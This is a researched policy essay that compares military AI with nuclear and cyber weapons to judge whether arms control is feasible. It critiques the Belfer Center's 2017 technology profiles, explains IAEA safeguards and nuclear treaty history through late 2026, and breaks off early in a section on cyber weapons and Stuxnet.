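# AI, nuclear weapons and information technology compared for arms control

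## How the Belfer Center report rates a military technology

Arms control is the practice of agreeing with other states, often adversaries, to limit weapons. Its best-known results concern nuclear weapons. Since the late 1960s most states have promised not to acquire them, and Washington and Moscow have at various times capped the numbers they deploy. Governments have done much less about the military use of computers and networks, and spying and sabotage continue there with hardly any binding limits. Artificial intelligence (AI) can be compared to both. It may change what armed forces can do, and how much harm they can cause, as much as nuclear weapons did. It is also software, which people can copy and run on ordinary-looking machines. Whether states could limit military AI depends partly on which resemblance matters more.

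*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published in July 2017 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, was an attempt by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan to compare AI with earlier military technologies on a common basis. IARPA, the research agency of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had requested the study, as Simonite reported in the *Wired* article *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017). Allen and Chan studied the early decades of four technologies that had transformed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology), when governments were still trying to understand them, and asked what AI had in common with the four.

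Allen and Chan wrote to advise the United States government. They set three goals for its policy: to preserve American technological leadership, to support peaceful and commercial use, and to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Arms control comes in mostly under the third. They rated each technology as a guide to managing it, not to explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. It is still natural to use the ratings for that purpose, because they cover the features that people usually cite when they call AI uncontrollable.

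### The terms

Arms control covers more than disarmament. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) apply the term to agreements on how states research, build, field or use a weapon, and they sort these agreements by the stage at which the limit applies. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions don't restrict the underlying technology, but they forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Some treaties permit production but cap the quantity, and some agreements restrict only how an army may use a weapon in wartime. Arms control doesn't have to be legally binding or even written down. Two enemies who each hold back because the other does are practising a kind of arms control. For Scharre and Lamberth, an agreement succeeds if it restrains states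 in practice, and few agreements succeed without any violations.

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information about what another state is doing, from verification, which is judging from that information whether the state is keeping its agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a missile base, which a government would then use to decide whether the missiles break a treaty. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a paper for the United States Congress, also separates monitoring methods by whether they depend on a treaty. Satellites, radars and electronic surveillance work from outside the other country's territory, and a government would run them whether or not it had signed anything. Inspectors and sensors on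 the other country's soil operate only where a treaty provides for them.

According to Woolf, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Such a treaty can be useful even if small violations go undetected.

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. A nuclear reactor, for example, can supply a city with electricity and produce plutonium for bombs. Information and communication technology (ICT) means computers, networks, software and encryption. Allen and Chan call its military side "cyber".

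A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Developers obtain the weights through a long computation on large amounts of data, called a training run, rather than writing them by hand. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Compute is computing power, and for a training run it means the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

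### Five features, three technologies

Allen and Chan describe each technology by five features, which they call its technology profile.

- **Destructive potential:** how much damage can the technology do?
- **Cost:** how much money does a state, or a smaller group, need in order to have it?
- **Complexity:** how much expertise does it take?
- **Dual use:** how far do the civilian and military sides draw on the same knowledge, people and equipment?
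- **Difficulty of monitoring:** how hard is it to find out what others are doing with the technology, and how easily can one party copy another's work?

For a government trying to keep a technology in check, the worst weapon would be one that does great damage, costs little, takes little skill, grows out of ordinary commerce and leaves nothing to photograph. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, but they are expensive and difficult to make and require large plants. Cyber weapons have most of the other traits but are less destructive. The profiles below are reduced to a few words each and leave out aerospace and biotechnology.

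| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | Below nuclear weapons | High |
| Cost | High | Low | Varied, potentially low |
| Complexity | High | Varied | Varied, potentially low |
| Dual use | High | High | High |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Lower | High | High |

The top entry in the AI column matches the one in the nuclear column, and nearly all the entries below it match those in the cyber column. Allen and Chan titled their discussion of the AI column "AI Technology Profile: A Worst-case Scenario?", and it is more accurate to keep the question mark when quoting the phrase.

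### The reasons behind the AI ratings

On destructive potential, Allen and Chan argued that future progress in AI could transform national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. This is a claim about importance, which is broader than destruction. They had in mind military effects, but also forged audio and video good enough to undermine trust in institutions, and automation on a scale that might leave developed countries with something like the "resource curse" of oil-dependent states. A society might fear all of these, but only the military effects resemble those of a bomb, and a single rating of "high" does not distinguish them from the rest.

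Allen and Chan used examples to argue that AI is a low-cost military technology. They cited AI capabilities that an organisation could have for under $1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of any nuclear programme. They also argued that a company developing long-range drones to deliver parcels has unintentionally developed something close to a long-range precision weapon, which a weak state or an armed group could buy. Previously, only rich states could strike accurately at a distance.

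Allen and Chan took their main example of complexity from hacking. An "advanced persistent threat" is a patient, hidden intrusion into a chosen network, and in 2017 it required a team of highly skilled people. Allen and Chan expected that AI might automate much of that labour, and that the capability could then be sold on the black market to buyers who would need very little skill to use it.

Dual use was the easiest rating to defend. Most advances in AI came from companies and universities, and private funding far exceeded United States government spending, so an armed force that wanted AI would draw on an industry that existed for other reasons. Allen and Chan thought governments had underestimated this kind of overlap before, with fatal results. Their example was the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, which Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied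 it for the MiG-15, a fighter that Western pilots then faced in the Korean War.

The Belfer Center report rates monitoring as poor on the grounds that AI development has "few if any physical markers". A uranium enrichment plant is a large industrial site with a recognisable purpose, but an office of programmers looks the same from above whether they are writing translation or targeting software.

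Much of this reasoning concerns the future. Allen and Chan wrote that AI "may" give weak states precision strike and that hacking "may" become automated, and their ratings for cost and complexity include the word "potentially". The nuclear column, by contrast, describes what happened. The comparison therefore sets roughly the worst AI future that Allen and Chan thought plausible beside the historical record of nuclear weapons. Such a forecast is useful to a government planning for danger, but it is weaker evidence about what AI is like at any particular moment, so each rating needs checking against what has happened since 2017.

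### What Allen and Chan concluded

The Belfer Center report called preventing the expanded military use of AI "likely impossible" and considered outright bans on AI in national security unrealistic. Allen told Simonite, "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible." The report compared AI to the aeroplane. In 1899 fear of bombing from the air led to an international treaty against armed aircraft, but states soon abandoned the restraint and fought in the air during the First World War.

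The aircraft example does not fully support that conclusion. The 1899 measure was a five-year moratorium that the powers let expire, so its end does not show that they broke a promise under pressure. Later attempts to limit bombing did fail in war, but Scharre and Lamberth argue that states held back at first, and that their restraint broke down because the agreed limits were hard to keep given how aircraft operated. The difference matters for AI because no treaty wording can stop an irresistible technology, but if the bombing limits failed because pilots could not observe them in practice, negotiators might do better with different limits.

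Allen and Chan thought that a general ban on military AI would not work, but that some regime to limit the risks was still needed. They wanted the National Security Council and the State Department to study which AI applications the United States should seek to restrict by treaty, which suggests they did not consider all such treaties hopeless. They also argued for what they called safe and effective technology management. In all four of their historical cases, they found that safety improved once the government had set up formal organisations responsible for it and given them money, talented staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. They therefore proposed dedicated AI safety organisations within the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and research into systems that fail safely.

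The Belfer Center report also argues that a technology's profile can change, and that governments can help change it. It says the United States has an interest in shaping how costly and complex military technologies are and whether they favour attack or defence. It gives stealth aircraft as an example of targeted investment that shifted the balance and built a lasting lead. A rating of "low" for cost in the table therefore describes the state of an industry at a given time, which both engineers and governments can change.

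### Testing the method

Dual use alone cannot explain why states have put substantial limits on nuclear weapons but very few on cyber weapons, because the table rates both technologies high on it. AI also rates high, and dual use is the feature people mention most often when they say that AI cannot be controlled. It could still matter in combination with something else, possibly how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use (distinguishability) or how widely the technology is used across armed forces and the economy (integration). The table's five features do not measure either of these separately.

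The other four features have the opposite defect, because nuclear and cyber technology differ on cost, complexity, destructive potential and monitoring all at once. Nuclear limits may have been possible because high cost kept the number of nuclear states small, because the weapons were visible, or because people feared annihilation. Comparing two cases that differ in four ways cannot show which explanation is right, and adding aerospace and biotechnology gives only four cases for five features.

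Biotechnology also doesn't fit the profile, which treats low cost and low complexity as making limits harder to enforce, since many parties can build a cheap, simple weapon in secret. Allen and Chan report in the same study that the United States went from aggressively developing biological weapons to renouncing them because the weapons were getting cheaper and simpler. A country with the largest conventional and nuclear forces gains little from a weapon that poorer enemies can also afford, and it has strong reason to want that weapon banned.

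Scharre and Lamberth separate these two effects by asking first whether states want a limit (its desirability) and then whether they could make one hold (its feasibility). They think arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, meaning needless suffering, indiscriminate killing, or a threat to stability or the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the line between permitted and banned is clear, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many must agree. Under this scheme, the low cost of biological weapons counts both for and against arms control, which a single "cost" column can't show, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

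Destructive potential raises the same difficulty. Great destructive power can make a weapon both horrifying and valuable, which gives states reasons both to restrict it and to keep it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration. Most states have accepted a complete ban on chemical weapons. The nuclear powers have accepted limits on their arsenals and on the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have kept the weapons, which are much more destructive than chemical ones and which they believe they cannot do without.

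The five factors leave out military value, which has a strong claim to be the most important. Scharre and Lamberth rank it first in deciding whether states want a limit. They build on earlier work by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who listed six and eight criteria, respectively, that help or hinder the regulation of weapons. The lists overlap only in part, but both writers treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the factor that matters most, and both find that states resist giving up a weapon that does something no other can. Neither claims that this always holds, and Scharre and Lamberth warn against concluding that states ban only useless weapons. Still, a profile that covers how much damage a technology does, but not how badly generals want it or whether anything else would serve them as well, omits a large part of what decides whether states want a limit.

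The report's rating also leaves out politics. How many states must agree and how clear the rule is both depend on more than the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful treaties while they were enemies, which Scharre and Lamberth connect with the two states holding most of the world's military power. They also observe that simple prohibitions, such as "no gas", last better than ambiguous ones. Arms control could therefore succeed or fail for the same technology, depending on the balance of power and how well the rule is drafted.

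The monitoring feature is also flawed because it combines two separate questions, whether a state can hide its work and whether others can copy it. Software is often easy both to hide and to copy, but a technology can have one property without the other. A state might run a large, conspicuous facility whose product fits on a portable drive and is easy to steal. Another might keep a small laboratory secret for years while relying on skills that cannot be stolen. The difference matters for arms control because concealment keeps inspectors from verifying compliance, while copying increases the number of parties an agreement has to cover.

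The difficulty of monitoring depends on the limit it is meant to support. Woolf points out that monitoring arrangements built for one agreement may be useless or unnecessary for another, because each set is fitted to its own treaty's restrictions. Counting a country's missile launchers, for example, is a different task from proving that one of its laboratories has never made a certain substance. The difficulty also depends on who is monitoring. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States has powerful technical means and large staffs of analysts, while many other countries must depend on international organisations. The same technology may therefore be difficult for Norway to monitor but not for the United States.

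The feature also leaves out the risk that a state will reveal its weaknesses by letting others look closely enough to confirm its compliance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that collecting information itself affects a state's security, although failed agreements are usually explained by the fear that the other side will cheat. By that reasoning, a technology could be easy to inspect and still be hard to limit, because its owners would not tolerate the inspection.

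The Belfer Center study rates technologies in words and gives reasons for its ratings. Neither its executive summary nor its lessons and recommendations give a threshold at which cost stops being low or destructive potential becomes high. The ratings are not arbitrary, since few people would dispute that a nuclear programme costs more than a piece of malicious code, but close calls rest on the two authors' judgement, and a reader who wants to update the AI column has no fixed scale to apply. For example, a capability that costs $1 million to use but $1 billion to create could be rated low or high cost, depending on whether one counts the user's cost or the developer's.

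The most serious problem with the AI profile is probably that it rates "AI" as one thing. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and contrasts it with a particular weapon such as a nuclear device. A single score for destructive potential would make little sense for the combustion engine, which powers both ambulances and tanks. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states probably can't agree to ban every military application of AI, but may be able to prohibit or regulate specific uses.

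The single rating also covers both making a model and using it. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which requires many specialised chips and the buildings and electricity to run them. Using a finished model takes far less compute, and copying its weights takes almost none. The "potentially low" cost and "few if any physical markers" describe copying fairly well but training badly. In 2017 the mistake was small, because the most capable models needed so much less compute that a well-funded laboratory could train them without a noticeable plant. Training runs have since grown, so a state that wanted to limit the making of frontier models would face a higher cost rating and a lower rating for difficulty of monitoring than a state that wanted to limit what people do with existing models.

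## Nuclear weapons: costly, visible and open to inspection

Nuclear arms control depends a great deal on the difference between making something and possessing it, which the Belfer profile blurs for AI. A finished warhead fits in the back of a lorry, where satellites can't detect it, but the material inside it comes from large, distinctive industrial plants. Governments have therefore concentrated on the plants and on the missiles and bombers that carry the warheads. They have never agreed on how to count the warheads in each other's stores.

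### What the bomb cost

Destructive potential needs the least explanation of the five features. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and an American test in the Pacific in 1954 released about a thousand times as much energy. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

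Allen and Chan put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, at $2 billion, or nearly 1% of American GDP in 1945. The spending was spread over several years, so the burden in any one year was smaller, but the government was paying for a weapon that might not have worked. Nuclear weapons stayed expensive, accounting for 11% of all United States federal spending between 1940 and 1996 by Allen and Chan's figures.

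The 11% figure covers the cost of a superpower's arsenal, including submarines, bombers and missiles. A state that wants only a few bombs pays far less, and Pakistan and North Korea have built them despite being poor. The "high" cost rating is best read as meaning that nuclear weapons are unaffordable for an armed group and a heavy burden for a poor state.

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to two sites that produced the explosive material, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Design has since become less of an obstacle. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

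Toby Ord (2022) sets out the scientific, engineering and political prerequisites for an atomic bomb, gives examples of countries that failed to meet them, and describes how successfully the Soviet Union spied on the American and British programmes. The spying is a useful test of the Belfer profile, which treats ease of copying as part of the difficulty of monitoring. Soviet agents obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers largely copied it for their first test in 1949. Copying saved time, but they still had to build their own reactor and separation plant to produce the plutonium, which was the most expensive step.

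### Why fissile material takes a large plant

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Bomb-makers have used two kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and producing either one is the main barrier to building a bomb.

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. In the usual modern method, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. Slightly more of the heavier gas gathers at the wall, and the operators draw off the lighter fraction. Each centrifuge separates the gas only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many of them in sequence, and a plant that makes useful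 quantities may hold thousands.

Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, and the same kind of machine does both jobs. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 7. To reach 3.67% enrichment, a level suitable for power-station fuel, it must remove about 810 of the other atoms. Removing about 180 more brings the mixture to 60%, and removing only about 4 more after that brings it to 90%, the level weapon designers prefer.

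Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it comes out in the used fuel, which is radioactive enough to kill anyone nearby without protection. In reprocessing, operators cut up this fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, all by remote control behind thick walls. Satellites can detect the reactor's heat. Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to trap and can be detected downwind.

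Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that assembling a weapon is much less visible than producing the fissile material for it, because engineers can do the assembly in a small laboratory or spread it over several sites. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore treated fissile material production as both the bottleneck and the warning sign.

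Some methods of enriching uranium are easier to hide than others. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium partly by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers in a building half a mile long. A centrifuge plant needs roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of separation and can fit in a hall under a mountain, as Iran's Fordow plant did. The Belfer rating of "lower" difficulty for monitoring nuclear weapons is right compared with software, but nuclear work is easier to hide than it was in 1945.

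Levite (2014), in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development*, reports a widespread belief that the routes to a bomb have multiplied and their costs have fallen as knowledge has spread. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing of centrifuge parts and AI systems that stand in for experienced engineers to make building a bomb easier still. They model the gap between a state's ability to hide a weapons programme and other states' ability to detect it. In their model, commercial demand steadily improves the tools for hiding, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal. Their starting scores, 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, reflect a judgement that detectors are ahead rather than a measurement, so the model illustrates the worry but does not show how large it is. They also cite Montgomery, who doubts that states will easily absorb such technologies into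 a nuclear programme. Better software may help a state design a plant, but the plant must still process tonnes of uranium to yield a few kilograms for a bomb.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards.

A country first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and submits the design of each plant that handles the material. Inspectors compare the design with the building, partly to make sure that no pipe or door leads somewhere it shouldn't.

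The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Inspectors start with the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end of the period. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes.

To judge how large a difference should cause alarm, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, with shorter deadlines for material that is closer to use in a weapon.

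| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is enough material for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

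Accounting alone is not enough at large plants. A large reprocessing plant might handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which about 1%, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. If the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen any. Critics of the IAEA also argue that the 8 kg threshold is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

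Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as the material accounts. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits, and the cameras record the ponds and stores where material should stay still. Inspectors also review the plant's operating records. If a seal is intact and the footage shows no movement, they don't need to weigh everything again.

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium too small for a cleaner to notice. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how highly enriched the uranium is. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several operations over several years, so the declaration could not have been complete.

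Routine inspections combine these methods. Inspectors visit on a schedule set by the detection targets, and sometimes at short notice. For most of the agency's history, they went mainly to places the government had declared. These visits were enough to catch a manager who diverted material from a known plant, but gave inspectors little chance of finding an undeclared one.

### Three bargains

What states would agree to depended on more than the methods of checking. After years of negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, Washington and Moscow were still arguing in early 1963 over the number of inspections allowed on Soviet soil each year. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three, while the Americans asked for seven. The Americans needed inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake,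 but the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would also spy.

Daley treats the figures of seven and three visits as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. No physicist had calculated that seven would be enough and three too few. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how people used that doubt. Opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how far a cheat could rely on this depended on the rock, the cost of digging and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, while supporters assumed harder ones.

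The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem of inspection by banning only tests that other countries could detect from outside, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permitted underground tests, because a ban on those would have required inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of new warheads, since testing moved underground and continued for decades. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Its monitoring network was built on well-prepared methods. According to Daley, an international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing and trying them out, much of that time before governments were ready to agree.

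The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required far more inspection but applied it unequally. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to open their civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed to pursue disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

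Only four states outside the recognised five have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them within about a decade. It is hard to say how much of the difference the treaty explains. Many countries had American protection or saw no use for a bomb, and the expense of fissile material would have deterred others anyway. Safeguards did allow neighbours to give up the option together, because each could find out whether the other was cheating at its declared plants.

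Agreements to limit missiles worked differently. Each superpower wanted to see what the other had. The first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, included a freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Negotiators chose launchers because each side could count them by satellite. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that stays in one place and has no civilian use. Neither side had to let inspectors in, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

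But the number of warheads kept rising because both countries fitted several to a single missile. A second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and capped the number of missiles that could carry multiple warheads. The United States never ratified it, but both countries broadly kept to its limits for some years.

To limit warheads directly, the two sides needed access to each other's bases. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and let inspectors visit bases. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the ceilings to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. On some visits, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile at the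 base carried, the inspectors picked one missile, and the crew opened its nose, keeping the contents covered. The inspectors could count the shapes under the cover without seeing the warheads' design.

That procedure solved the spying problem that negotiators had failed to overcome in 1963. It was possible partly because a missile base has one purpose, so an inspector who confirms the count learns little about the rest of the country's economy. Political conditions also helped, because both governments had thousands more warheads than they needed and a small violation would not have changed the balance between them.

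### What went wrong

India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it had not signed the NPT, and the IAEA had no inspectors at the reactor. Without inspections, the promise did not stop Indian scientists from extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and using it in a device they exploded in 1974, which their government described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Supplier countries responded to the test by forming a group to coordinate controls on nuclear exports.

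Iraq, by contrast, was a party to the treaty and did have inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme, parts of which had operated at the same site as buildings they had been visiting. Allison and Herzog trace the next reform, the Additional Protocol, to this discovery and to North Korea's incomplete declaration. The protocol gives the IAEA wider rights of access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material, but only in countries that agree to it. Later the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, turned out to have been selling centrifuge technology to other governments for years. Syria had nearly finished a reactor in the desert, unknown to the IAEA, when Israel bombed it in 2007.

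These cases weaken the claim that nuclear programmes are easy to see. They are easy to see once somebody knows where to look, and most of the late discoveries were late because outsiders did not know the location. But most secret programmes were discovered before they produced a bomb, which suggests that building the plants took long enough to give outsiders several chances to find them.

Detecting a violation did not always stop a weapons programme. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and threatened to leave the NPT. It left ten years later and tested a weapon in 2006. Safeguards had alerted other governments, but they could not agree on a way to stop the programme with consequences they were willing to accept.

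Arms control also did little about accidents. Allen and Chan judged that luck had helped to prevent them. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the case concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. Limiting the number of bombs would not have made that switch more reliable, which required better engineering by the country that owned the bombs.

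### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Inspections had stopped years earlier, first because of the pandemic in 2020 and then because Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so in its last years the treaty relied more on declared restraint than on verification. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says it never received a reply, according to VietNamNet.

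*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode recorded that week, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* described the two countries as having no treaty limits, no informal understanding and no talks on new limits, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements survive, such as one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they are meant to prevent misunderstandings and do not limit weapons.

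The technical means of checking have not got worse. Satellites can still count silos, and the American and Russian governments know how to run an inspection. But more countries now matter to an agreement. Washington will discuss new limits only if China takes part. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make deep cuts first. Russia wants the British and French arsenals included, and in March France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the size. The Cold War treaties had to balance only two large arsenals. A third makes an equal ceiling hard to define, since equality would require either an enormous Chinese build-up or American and Russian cuts to a fraction of present numbers.

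Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also proposed a crisis communication channel. That would be a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of war without limiting weapons, which makes it easier to agree on.

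The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. They meet about every five years to review it, and on 22 May 2026 the review conference in New York closed without a final document for the third time running. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, had produced four drafts. The Straits Times reports that successive compromises removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

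Observers disagree about why the conference failed to reach consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to one regional issue, Iran, and says the two previous conferences deadlocked over other regional issues. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also points to references to Iran that the United States insisted on, but adds that the five recognised nuclear powers had already blocked any meaningful new step on disarmament. The two accounts are compatible, since Iran can explain the final collapse and the nuclear powers' refusal can explain why so little was left to adopt.

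Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). That may be too strong, because the treaty's obligations and the safeguards agreements do not depend on a final document, and members expressed support for the treaty throughout the conference. Still, half a year later, Khotcholava sees the same divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

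Iran is the hardest current test of safeguards. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first strikes, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), though inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

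In November the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, and it proposed a gradual return. It also reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews notes that this is not evidence of diversion. Iran denies wanting a bomb.

Safeguards depend heavily on access. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The uranium enriched to 60% is also hard to track, because a few hundred kilograms in sealed cylinders are much easier to move and hide than the centrifuges that produced them. If inspectors return, they will have to find and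 measure the stock again, without a continuous record from seals or cameras since June 2025.

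## Computing and cyber weapons: cheap, hidden and hard to limit

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in a study of dual-use technologies, uses "cyber weapon" to mean a program designed to disrupt, damage or spy on someone else's computers, or to damage the machinery those computers control. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium, plutonium and missiles, but an inspector looking for a cyber weapon would have to find a file that could be on any computer in the country, and on several at once.

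A cyber weapon has two parts. The first gets into the target system, usually through a vulnerability, a flaw that the defenders have not repaired. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, specialists call it a "zero-day", because the defenders have had no days to respond. The second part, the payload, is the code that runs once the attacker is inside. It may copy files, erase them or change a machine's settings.

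### The five features

Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, is the standard example of a cyber weapon that broke physical equipment. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021), the attackers infected an employee's private computer by email, and the employee unknowingly carried the program into the plant on a USB drive. Stuxnet then searched for the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges. It ran the centrifuges too fast and then too slow, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings.

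Estimates of the damage differ. The American Academy puts it at about 1,000 centrifuges, the Cato Institute at up to 10% of Iran's centrifuge capacity, and Allen and Chan at one-fifth of its centrifuges. Both fractions may refer to the same 1,000 or so centrifuges, because Natanz had nearly 9,000 installed in late 2009 but was using fewer than half of them. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months. The June 2025 bombing did far more damage to Iran's nuclear programme.

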